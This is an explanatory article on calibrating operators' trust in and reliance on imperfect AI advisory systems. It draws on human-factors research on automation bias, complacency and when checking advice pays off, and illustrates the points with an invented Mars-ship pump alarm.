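# Trust in Automation as a Design Variable: Calibrating Operators' Reliance on AI Advisory Systems

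## What does it mean to treat trust as a design variable?

Treating trust as a design variable means deciding in advance how far a system's operators should depend on it in each kind of situation, then building the system and training the operators so that they depend on it to that extent. Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Its researchers study when people depend on good but imperfect machines and how design affects that dependence. Much of their work concerns advisory systems, which inform or recommend while an operator or crew decides, acts and answers for the outcome. An advisory system does no good if its operators ignore it, and it can do harm if they follow it when it is wrong.

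### A pump alarm far from Earth

In an invented example, four astronauts are on their way to Mars. A radio message takes twelve minutes to reach Earth, so the crew must wait at least twenty-four minutes for an answer. An alarm sounds for pump B, which drives coolant past the ship's main computers. The pump's flow sensor shows half the normal flow, but the computers are no warmer than before. The pump may be failing, or it may be fine and the sensor broken. If the pump is failing, the crew has perhaps twenty minutes before the computers overheat. Pump A is the only spare, and every hour it runs wears it down, so the crew doesn't want to switch to it unnecessarily.

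The engineer on watch asks the onboard assistant what to do. The assistant is a language model with access to the ship's procedures, maintenance log and live sensor data. It can find and quote the procedure for a low-flow alarm, report readings, offer a diagnosis and estimate how much time is left. It nearly always finds the right procedure, but only about seven in ten of its diagnoses are correct. The engineer can follow an answer at once, ignore it, or check it first, for instance by opening the procedure or comparing the flow reading with the current the pump's motor draws.

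### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary much later research uses, defines trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that a system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is vulnerable to a bad one. Reliance is a behaviour, and the engineer relies on the assistant by acting on its answer, with or without checking it.

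Before Lee and See, researchers often confused trust with reliance. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention, and some writers defined it as the state of risk a person enters by depending on someone. Lee and See sorted these definitions using a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour where circumstances allow. The engineer remembers that the assistant found the right procedure last week (a belief), feels confident in it (trust, an attitude), means to follow its advice (an intention) and switches pumps (reliance, a behaviour). Other factors can interfere at each step, so anyone who infers trust from behaviour alone will mistake their influence for trust.

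Factors other than trust, such as workload, also affect reliance. An engineer who doubts the diagnosis may still follow it because two other alarms are sounding and nobody is free to check. Time can reduce reliance, since an engineer who trusts the assistant completely may skip it because reading the panel is quicker than typing a question.

Self-confidence also matters, since an engineer who rebuilt pump B last month will probably overrule the assistant more readily than a colleague who has never opened it. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied this in four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which people could run manually or partly through three automatic controllers. A model that combined their ratings of trust and self-confidence with each person's standing bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and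 86.5% of the variance in their use of the controllers, so the close fit can't be attributed to trust alone. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that performed exactly as well as they did, because the experimenters had based it on the participants' behaviour.

The strength of the link between trust and reliance is less certain than the older literature suggests. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that operators of a simulated plant used the automation they trusted, took over by hand from automation they distrusted, and watched trusted automation less. But FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2021, and records it as a failure because the data patterns did not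 match the originals. Lee's experiments still support a link, though Moray supervised those too. Designers would be unwise to assume that a given change in trust produces a known change in reliance.

No one can observe trust directly. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, describes it as an internal state that researchers have to infer from what operators do or what they report feeling (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003).

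### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See plot an operator's trust in automation against what the automation can do. Capability is on the horizontal axis and trust is on the vertical axis. Along the diagonal the two match, which Lee and See call calibrated trust. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. A crew that treats the assistant's diagnoses as practically certain, when three in ten are wrong, is well above the diagonal. A crew that refuses to use the procedures the assistant finds is well below it. The graph is more useful for thinking about trust than for measuring it, because a trust rating of seven out of ten and a success rate of 70% are not in the same units.

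Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of fault. Suppose the assistant's seven in ten is an average over two equally frequent kinds: it diagnoses nine in ten electrical faults correctly but only five in ten mechanical ones. A crew that trusts every diagnosis moderately will trust the assistant too little on electrical faults and too much on mechanical ones. This crew's trust has poor resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

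Functional specificity is the degree to which an operator trusts each part, function and mode of a system separately. The engineer shows it by trusting the assistant to find procedures while doubting its diagnoses. An engineer without it judges the assistant as a whole, and so believes its next diagnosis too readily after a run of well-chosen procedures. In experiments on simulated plants, operators distinguished between separate controllers to some degree.

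Capability also changes over time, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows it. If the assistant lost its link to the sensors this morning and has been answering from old readings ever since, the crew's trust in those answers ought to have dropped this morning and ought to recover when the link does. People are slower than that. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation describes fairly well how trust responds to a fault. In an idealised version, where trust T eventually settles at the true capability C,

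dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

and the gap between trust and capability shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ) after a sudden change. The time constant τ expresses temporal specificity. With a τ of ten days, a crew would have closed only about a tenth of the gap one day after the link failed. With a τ of two hours it would have closed nearly all of it by the evening.

Real trust is less orderly than the equation. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. The second finding is encouraging for designers because it means operators can work with a known weakness.

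Lee and See divide what operators can know about a system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, such as the assistant's record on earlier pump alarms. Process is how it works. How far the engineer should believe the steps on the screen depends heavily on whether they come from the ship's own procedure or from the model's general training. Purpose is what the designers built the system for. The crew should know, for example, if the designers built the assistant to find documents and added diagnosis late.

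A new crew has seen little of the assistant's performance, so the crew's trust has to start from something else. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of what the automation was for, and they began with high trust in its purpose before they had seen much of it work. Lee and See note, from research on trust between people, that trust based on only one thing tends to be fragile. They also warn that supplying information is not enough, because people rely on category, reputation and feeling as well as calculation, and a vivid instance can affect them more than a percentage. A crew may therefore learn more about the assistant from watching it misdiagnose a pump in training than from reading "70%" in a manual.

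### Misuse, disuse, abuse and the meaning of silence

When operators trust a system more or less than its capability warrants, they tend to rely on it too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave these errors their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, in which the operator fails to monitor a system that needed checking or makes a biased decision by following it. Lee and See's examples include the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in after the automatic navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers often make more likely by setting the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real fault is.

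Their last term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on operators, who are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. On the Mars ship, it would be abuse to remove the crew's own flow gauge because the assistant already reads the sensor. The engineer would then have less to check an answer against, and might over-rely on the assistant for lack of an alternative or give up on it after one bad experience. Parasuraman and Riley also say that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. So when an operator relies on automation too much or too little, an earlier design decision may be the cause.

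Over-reliance also takes different forms depending on whether the system has reported anything. In 2001, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alarm or a recommendation. Reliance on silence is taking no action because the aid has reported nothing. Meyer calls this second response simply "reliance", but the longer term is clearer because reliance in the general sense covers both. Lee and See report that people in Meyer's research were more cautious with automation that called for compliance.

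In the example, the engineer complies with the system by responding to the alarm for pump B. The crew also relies on the system's silence, because nobody has looked at pump A for a week while no alarm has sounded for it. Crews tend to discover misplaced compliance sooner than misplaced reliance. If the alarm was false, someone opens pump B, finds it healthy and remembers. If the system missed a fault in pump A, the crew doesn't find out until they need the pump. Crews can also rely on what a conversational assistant leaves out of its answers, which is less obvious. If it recommends switching to pump A without mentioning the worn bearing recorded in the maintenance log, the crew will probably assume that pump A is in good order.

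### Choosing the reliance, then designing for it

Treating trust as a design variable means deciding how operators should rely on the system in each situation, then choosing the system's behaviour, its displays and the operators' training to bring that reliance about. The designer can't set trust directly, because the system is only one of several influences on it. Similarly, road engineers can't set a car's speed, so they choose the speed they want and design the curves, widths and signs to suit it.

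For the pump alarm, a designer might write down targets like these, which are as invented as the ship.

| Situation | Reliance wanted | Design choices meant to produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant finds a procedure | Follow it after a glance at its title and revision date | Show the original page, with its date |
| The assistant reports a sensor reading | Accept it if it is fresh, look at the panel if it is old | Print the time of measurement beside every value |
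| The assistant offers a diagnosis | Treat it as a lead, and check one independent reading before touching the pump | Display the reading that would confirm or refute it; include wrong diagnoses in training |
| The assistant has reported nothing about pump A | Do not take this as evidence of health | List the equipment that the assistant does not monitor; schedule inspections by hand |

Each target specifies how much checking a crew should do for one function under stated conditions, rather than telling them to "trust the assistant" or "be careful with the assistant". An observer could therefore watch a crew in a simulator and see whether they do it. The right amount of checking depends on how likely errors are and how serious their consequences would be. Some researchers doubt that trust should be the target, because reliance decides the outcome. The table would still hold under that objection,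 because trust appears in it only as a means.

The usual alternative to treating trust as a design variable is to maximise it, which Lee and See's first recommendation to designers opposes: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) separates trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and points out that people often trust systems that do not deserve it. Raising trust helps with disuse but not with over-reliance. Lowering trust across the board does not solve over-reliance either, because operators then rely less on good answers as well as bad ones. They need a way to recognise the particular cases in which relying on the system would be a mistake. The paper also proposes that distrust is a separate dimension from trust, so an operator can have high levels of both. It acknowledges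 that the evidence for this is thin, but the argument against maximising trust does not depend on it.

Maximising trust is tempting partly because it is easy. Lee and See describe studies in which trust rose with features unrelated to accuracy, such as cool colours and balanced layouts on web pages. In one study, detailed pictures made pilots more inclined to follow an advisory aid blindly, so a designer who measured success by trust ratings would add them.

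Leaving trust to chance creates a different problem because, in Lee and See's account, trust and reliance feed back on each other. An operator who starts out slightly doubtful leaves the system off, sees little of what it can do, and so has no reason to trust it more. One who starts out slightly more willing turns it on, sees it succeed, watches it less, and may miss its occasional faults, so trust keeps rising. A small difference on the first day could therefore leave two members of the same crew at opposite extremes, and neither one's level of trust would be much evidence of how well the system works.

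Some evidence suggests that deliberate design does better. Lee and See cite a signal detection experiment in which the brightness of each source on the display indicated its reliability, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. Kelly and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and others in which university students using aids to identify combat targets performed better when told under what conditions the aid was likely to err. Kelly and colleagues also report that air traffic controllers came to accept and rely on short-term conflict alert, a warning that two aircraft may come too close, despite known problems with its reliability. The reviewers think this is because controllers trust automation when they understand its limits and can see its benefits.

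Treating trust as a design variable can mean choosing a less capable system. A more accurate system may need algorithms that no operator can follow, and Lee and See suggest that a simpler one will sometimes work better because operators can tell when to believe it. They leave open how often this happens and how far displays and training can remove the conflict between accuracy and ease of understanding. For some time-critical decisions, they would give the automation final authority, in which case the operator's trust no longer affects the outcome.

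### From process control to language models

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied supervisory control, suggested in the 1970s that trust might govern how people use machines as it governs how they deal with each other. Kelly and colleagues trace the start of experimental work to Bonnie Muir's doctoral research in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, first published in 1987. Muir's 1987 paper was about decision aids, so design was part of the subject from the beginning. Lee's experiments then added self-confidence as a factor, Parasuraman and Riley named the kinds of failure, and Lee and See combined this work, with appropriate reliance as the goal.

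Most of the early experiments used controllers with one narrow job, such as running a pump. AI research has adopted the vocabulary of those experiments, but not always their goal. Visser and colleagues found that many studies of explainable AI (methods that show why a model gave its output) assume that explanations should increase trust. They attribute this assumption to neglect of the fact that explanations can also reveal when an output is wrong.

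Work from 2026 keeps much of the older framework. *Proactive Computing* (2026), on systems that act without being asked, uses Lee and See's definition of trust and concludes that such systems must learn when not to act. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) starts from the comparison Lee studied, in which people tend to delegate when their trust in the system exceeds their confidence in themselves. The paper treats the choice to accept or reject an AI's contribution as the basic unit of interaction. That keeps the experiments clean, but it leaves out decisions about checking, which are most of the decisions the engineer on the Mars ship has to make.

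Conversation is the least familiar element. An assistant that finds procedures, reads sensors and makes diagnoses in the same fluent prose gives operators few signs of which job it does badly, so functional specificity is probably harder to achieve than it was with separate controllers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments confined advice to fixed formats such as yes-or-no cues. Open-ended conversation might improve calibration by revealing more about the adviser's competence, or worsen it through rhetoric and appeals to authority. According to the paper, it is unknown how people calibrate to advice over repeated natural conversations.

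## How much should an operator rely on imperfect advice?

Over-reliance and under-reliance are defined relative to a correct amount of reliance. In decision theory, that amount depends on the probability that the advice is right, the time and effort needed to check it, and the harm from acting on it when it is wrong. People often misjudge the probability because it depends on how common faults are as well as on how good the system is.

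### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 2% of the checks a monitoring system makes on the ship's pumps involve a real fault. The alarm sounds for 95% of the faults, and it also sounds in 5% of the checks on sound pumps. In 10,000 checks, the counts would be:

| | Pump faulty | Pump sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Silence | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are real, or about 28%, so an engineer who reads "95%" in the manual and expects nearly every alarm to be real will be wrong most of the time. Silence is wrong only about once in 900 times. Statisticians call the share of alarms that are real the positive predictive value, and the share of silences that are correct the negative predictive value. How readily operators comply with alarms should depend on the positive value, and how much they rely on silence should depend on the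 negative one, so compliance and reliance need different targets.

The share of alarms that are real and the share of silences that are correct both depend on the base rate, or how common faults are. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gave five groups of people the same simulated threat detector and varied only how often threats appeared. When 10% of trials contained a threat, 18% of alarms were real and 96% of silences were correct. When 50% did, 67% of alarms were real and 75% of silences were correct. Experimenters usually make hazards more common than they are in real operations. A crew trained in a simulator where faults are common could therefore learn to trust alarms too much and silence too little.

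### What a check is worth

Let p be the probability that the advice is right. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and costs c, and that acting on wrong advice costs L. Following the advice unchecked then loses (1 − p)L on average, so the operator should do it only when

(1 − p)L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L.

With L = 100 and c = 2, the break-even reliability is 98%. The onboard assistant's diagnoses are right 70% of the time, so acting on one unchecked carries an expected loss of 30, compared with 2 for checking it. Checking would still be worthwhile if the assistant were right 95% of the time. An engineer who keeps checking its diagnoses may look distrustful but is relying on the assistant correctly.

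By the same figures, the crew should check every pump alarm, since acting on an alarm without checking it loses 72 on average. Trusting the system when it is silent loses only about 0.1. A missed fault may cause a much larger loss than an unnecessary pump switch, but that loss would have to exceed about 1,900 to justify checking every silence. Occasional inspections are more worthwhile than that figure suggests, because one inspection can reveal a fault that the system has been missing for weeks.

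Operators can also ignore an alarm, and Schuler sets out a rule, credited to Yang, that covers all three responses. If M is the cost of failing to act on a real alarm, checking is the best choice when

c/M < p < 1 − c/L.

The operator should ignore the alarm below that range and comply with it above. A similar comparison of losses determines when the system itself should abstain. If the operator loses enough by checking, the range disappears. In Schuler's experiment, 125 people tracked a moving target with a joystick while the detector announced threats. They could check by looking at camera images, but they lost about 4 points of tracking score by doing so, and a correct answer about a threat earned only 5. By the rule, they should never have checked. The best policy was to obey every alarm in the two groups where most alarms were real and to ignore every alarm in the other three.

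Four of the five groups moved towards that policy, but in the last quarter of the session the groups still checked between 40% and 65% of alarms. By this standard, they relied too little on the detector where most alarms were real, and elsewhere they wasted effort checking alarms they should have ignored. The standard is rough here because Schuler estimated the cost of checking by comparing trials on which people chose to check with trials on which they didn't.

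### Fallible checks, shared errors and short time

Real checks miss errors and sometimes lead people to reject good advice. Let d be the probability that a check corrects a wrong answer, and f the probability that it makes the operator reject a right one. If both kinds of wrong action cost L, a check is worth making when

(1 − p)dL − pfL > c.

With the same costs as before, a check that catches only half of the errors lowers the break-even reliability from 98% to 96%. If the check also overturns 2% of correct answers, the break-even falls to about 92%. The operator should then follow advice that is between about 92% and 98% reliable without checking it, even though a perfect check would have been worthwhile. The advice is no safer than it was, so a designer would do better to improve the check.

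*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models how the quality of a check depends on the people and tools behind it. The model adds the precision of three independent sources: baseline evidence (I₀), human skill (K) applied over N inspection steps, and an automated checker (G). The probability of missing an error of size b is

Φ(a − b√(I₀ + NK + G)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a is a constant that fixes the false-alarm rate. With b = 1, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a total precision of 9, the check misses about 9% of errors. If the automated checker supplied 5 of the 9 and then breaks down, the check misses 36%. A crew whose own skill has faded may therefore see no harm from it until the checker fails.

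The model assumes independent sources, but an operator and an adviser often make errors on the same cases. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of its diagnoses wrong and the engineer's check misses a fifth of those errors, whatever their cause. Then 2% of diagnoses will be wrong and go undetected. But if half of the assistant's errors come from a bad flow sensor, and the engineer checks by reading the same sensor, the check will catch none of those errors. The undetected share will rise to 6%, and the engineer will feel just as reassured. Measuring the pump motor's current is a better check because it does not depend on the flow sensor.

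Time pressure raises c because delay can do damage. If a check takes long enough to add a 5% chance of losing 100, c rises from 2 to 7 and the break-even falls to 93%. When there is no time to check, the operator should comply if pM is greater than (1 − p)L. If failing to replace a broken pump would mean a loss of 1,000 and replacing a working one a loss of 20, the engineer should act on any alarm with more than a 2% chance of being real, including one that is false 72% of the time.

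In some settings this reasoning leaves the operator with nothing to decide. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a case in which a sensor reports that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Given the costs, the operator should start cleaning at every alert, even one that seems false, and so contributes nothing to the choice. Designers could then consider automating the response. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on the error rates of each, the costs of errors and the base rate of failures.

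A heavy workload has much the same effect as a shortage of time. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where people ignored many alarms if most were false and they could not check them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, but went back to ignoring them when a second task became more demanding.

### Does an aid need to be 70% reliable?

The best-known estimate is that a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm, must be more than about 70% reliable to help at all. The engineering psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reached this figure in 2007 by pooling only experiments that compared people with and without the aid, let them see the raw data, and made them aware that the aid could err. According to Schuler, they took 35 data points from 20 studies and found that the aid's reliability explained 41% of the variance in the change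 in performance. When reliability was below about 70%, people did worse than with no aid.

In *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) called that analysis informal and carried out a more rigorous one on 12 studies. They put the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so the evidence doesn't support a sharp cutoff at 70%.

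Reliability in these analyses means the percentage of correct responses, which is a poor measure when faults are rare. Rein and colleagues assessed a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and below the interval when they counted none. By this measure, the pump alarm is 95% reliable even though most of its alarms are false, and an alarm that never sounded would be 98% reliable.

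An aid can also help with one task at the expense of another. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, alarms that were only 68.75% reliable still improved monitoring compared with no alarms, but at that level people needed more attentional effort and did relatively worse on a concurrent task. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, warn that people may keep relying on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

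Operators may need to check an aid's advice even when it is right more than 70% of the time. With the costs used above, an aid that is right 80% of the time may be well worth having, yet the operator should check everything it recommends. Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies found that people tend to switch from checking to following blindly when about 70% of alarms are real, or about 60% of silences are correct. Schuler takes the similarity to Wickens and Dixon's 70% figure as a sign that people check appropriately, but 70% is the right point to switch only if a check costs 30% as much as a wrong action. The data on checking came from just three papers for alarms and two for silences.

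### Are false alarms worse than misses?

A designer who makes an alarm more sensitive gets fewer misses and more false alarms. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who tracked a target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were 60% reliable. Over 80 trials, one of these imperfect aids gave 32 false alarms and no misses, while the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The experimenters told both of these groups which kind of error to expect.

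Misses affected operators as the theory predicts. People with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as people with the perfect aid, but they watched the gauge more closely and accepted the aid's silence in only 5% of the cases where it missed a fault. False alarms harmed performance more. People with the false-alarm-prone aid detected faults less accurately than people with no aid, and took 1.91 seconds to respond against 0.82. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group while their aid was silent, even though its silence was never wrong. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms, being more noticeable than misses, may lower trust in the aid as a whole, which would be a failure of functional specificity.

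Other experiments make it doubtful that false alarms are always worse than misses. Schuler reports that Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a traffic alert that was about 75% reliable, and that the pilots did better when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equally common. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, found no evidence that false alarms did more harm than misses in simulated baggage screening with a 95%-reliable aid. Dixon and colleagues had only eight people in each group and unusually poor aids, and faults occurred on half of their trials. Their result justifies testing whether false alarms also make operators rely less on an aid's silence, but it gives little support for making every alarm less sensitive.

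People may also be less biased about the two errors than they appear. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which unchecked compliance with alarms fell by about a quarter when the share of real alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Unchecked reliance on silence fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. The experimenters concluded that people are especially anxious to avoid omission errors. But the error rate roughly tripled in both cases, from 10% to 30% and from 2% to 7%, so people may have been responding to the proportional change.

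### When two are better than one

If operators relied on advice perfectly, a person and an AI together would never do worse than the better of the two alone, leaving aside the effort of checking. In practice, they usually do worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the ​combination beat the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, it fell short of the AI by 0.54.

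Two tasks from one of those experiments show the difference. The AI was 73% accurate at both. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

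A strong adviser is also hard to improve on. Overruling an AI raises accuracy only if the operator corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − p)d > pf, where p is the AI's accuracy, d is the share of its wrong answers that the operator corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the operator rejects. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an operator who rejects 5% of its right answers must correct 45% of its wrong ones just to match the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same operator would lower accuracy even by correcting every wrong answer.

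Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, the pair did worse by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this analysis was exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

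Better information about individual answers might help operators decide when to rely on the AI. In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. However, how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones seems to matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) held an AI's accuracy at 66% and found that more participants beat both the AI and their own unaided score when the AI's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

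Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had a single session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the correct answer. When people saw explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so another difference between them may explain the result. A crew that trains for months on cases with known answers could plausibly do better than these averages.

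## Why do crews over-rely on systems that usually work?

Complacency and automation bias account for most over-reliance on systems that usually work. Complacent operators check a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, because it has given them little reason to look. The crew of the Mars ship is complacent if nobody looks at pump A's gauges for a month because no alarm has sounded. Operators show automation bias when they use the system's output instead of looking for information themselves. The engineer does this by reading "pump B is failing" and shutting the pump down without checking the motor current.

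Complacency and automation bias can both lead to omission errors, in which operators miss a problem that the aid did not report. Commission errors, in which operators follow an aid that is wrong, come mainly from automation bias. Writers on AI often use one name for both mechanisms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which would include complacency. Designers have reason to distinguish the two, because a complacent crew must be prompted to check the system, and a crew with automation bias to check other sources.

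### How attention leaves a steady system

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

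High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because one of the constant routines was unreliable. Perhaps people have no reason to reconsider how often they check a system that behaves the same way throughout. Competing work also mattered. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so they were able to see the failures but attended to other tasks when they had them.

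Bainbridge (1983) is more pessimistic about monitoring in *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial control rooms. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Parasuraman and colleagues' sessions were no longer than that, so their result doesn't show how well people monitor during an all-night watch. Making operators keep a log is an old way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

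### The ironies of automation and the loss of skill

Bainbridge's main irony is that designers who regard people as unreliable and try to remove them from the system still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. The computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has little basis for doing so if the designers automated the task because human judgment wasn't good enough.

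Skill loss makes checking even harder. An experienced operator can move a chemical process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. The experienced operator's sense of timing fades without practice, so someone who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a novice. Clumsy adjustments also make faults harder to diagnose, because the operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from the last adjustment.

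Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching doesn't replace that. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just been summoned by an alarm hasn't had that time. On the Mars ship, the computers may overheat in twenty minutes, and the operator could need all of that time to understand what is happening.

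Automation can also hide the fault the operator is meant to find. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and by then the trend may be out of control. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

Skill loss may not show for years. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by selected studies, and it doesn't measure how fast skills decline. More recently, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites work on endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which reported that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI's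 recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without it.

### When advice replaces the search

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier led the best-known experiments on automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever they passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but that the gauges and map were always right.

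The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more events, about 89 of the 100 compared with about 84 for those without it.

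These students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Underestimating a system is evidently not enough to make people check it. Feeling less responsible may have contributed, since students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

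Mosier, Skitka and Heers observed professional pilots making the same kinds of error in simulated flights. The pilots were used to computerised cockpits and flew alone rather than in crews.

The experimenters tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

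Skitka offers two explanations for commission errors: people may not look at other information, or they may look but give it too little weight. Asking them afterwards won't settle which is right, because they may sincerely report having checked when they did not. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing the cues they expected, even when those cues had not been there.

### Does a second person catch what the first misses?

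Engineers duplicate components because independent failures seldom coincide. If one component fails one time in ten, two independent ones fail together one time in a hundred. Skitka tested whether adding a second person improves reliability in a similar way. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to monitor and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

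Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Crew size made no significant difference to either figure. A person who misses 1.85 events in six misses about 31%, so two such people watching independently would both miss fewer than 10%, or about 0.6 events in six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, though it could have missed a small one. The journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reports that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error. A parallel NASA study found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it included no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

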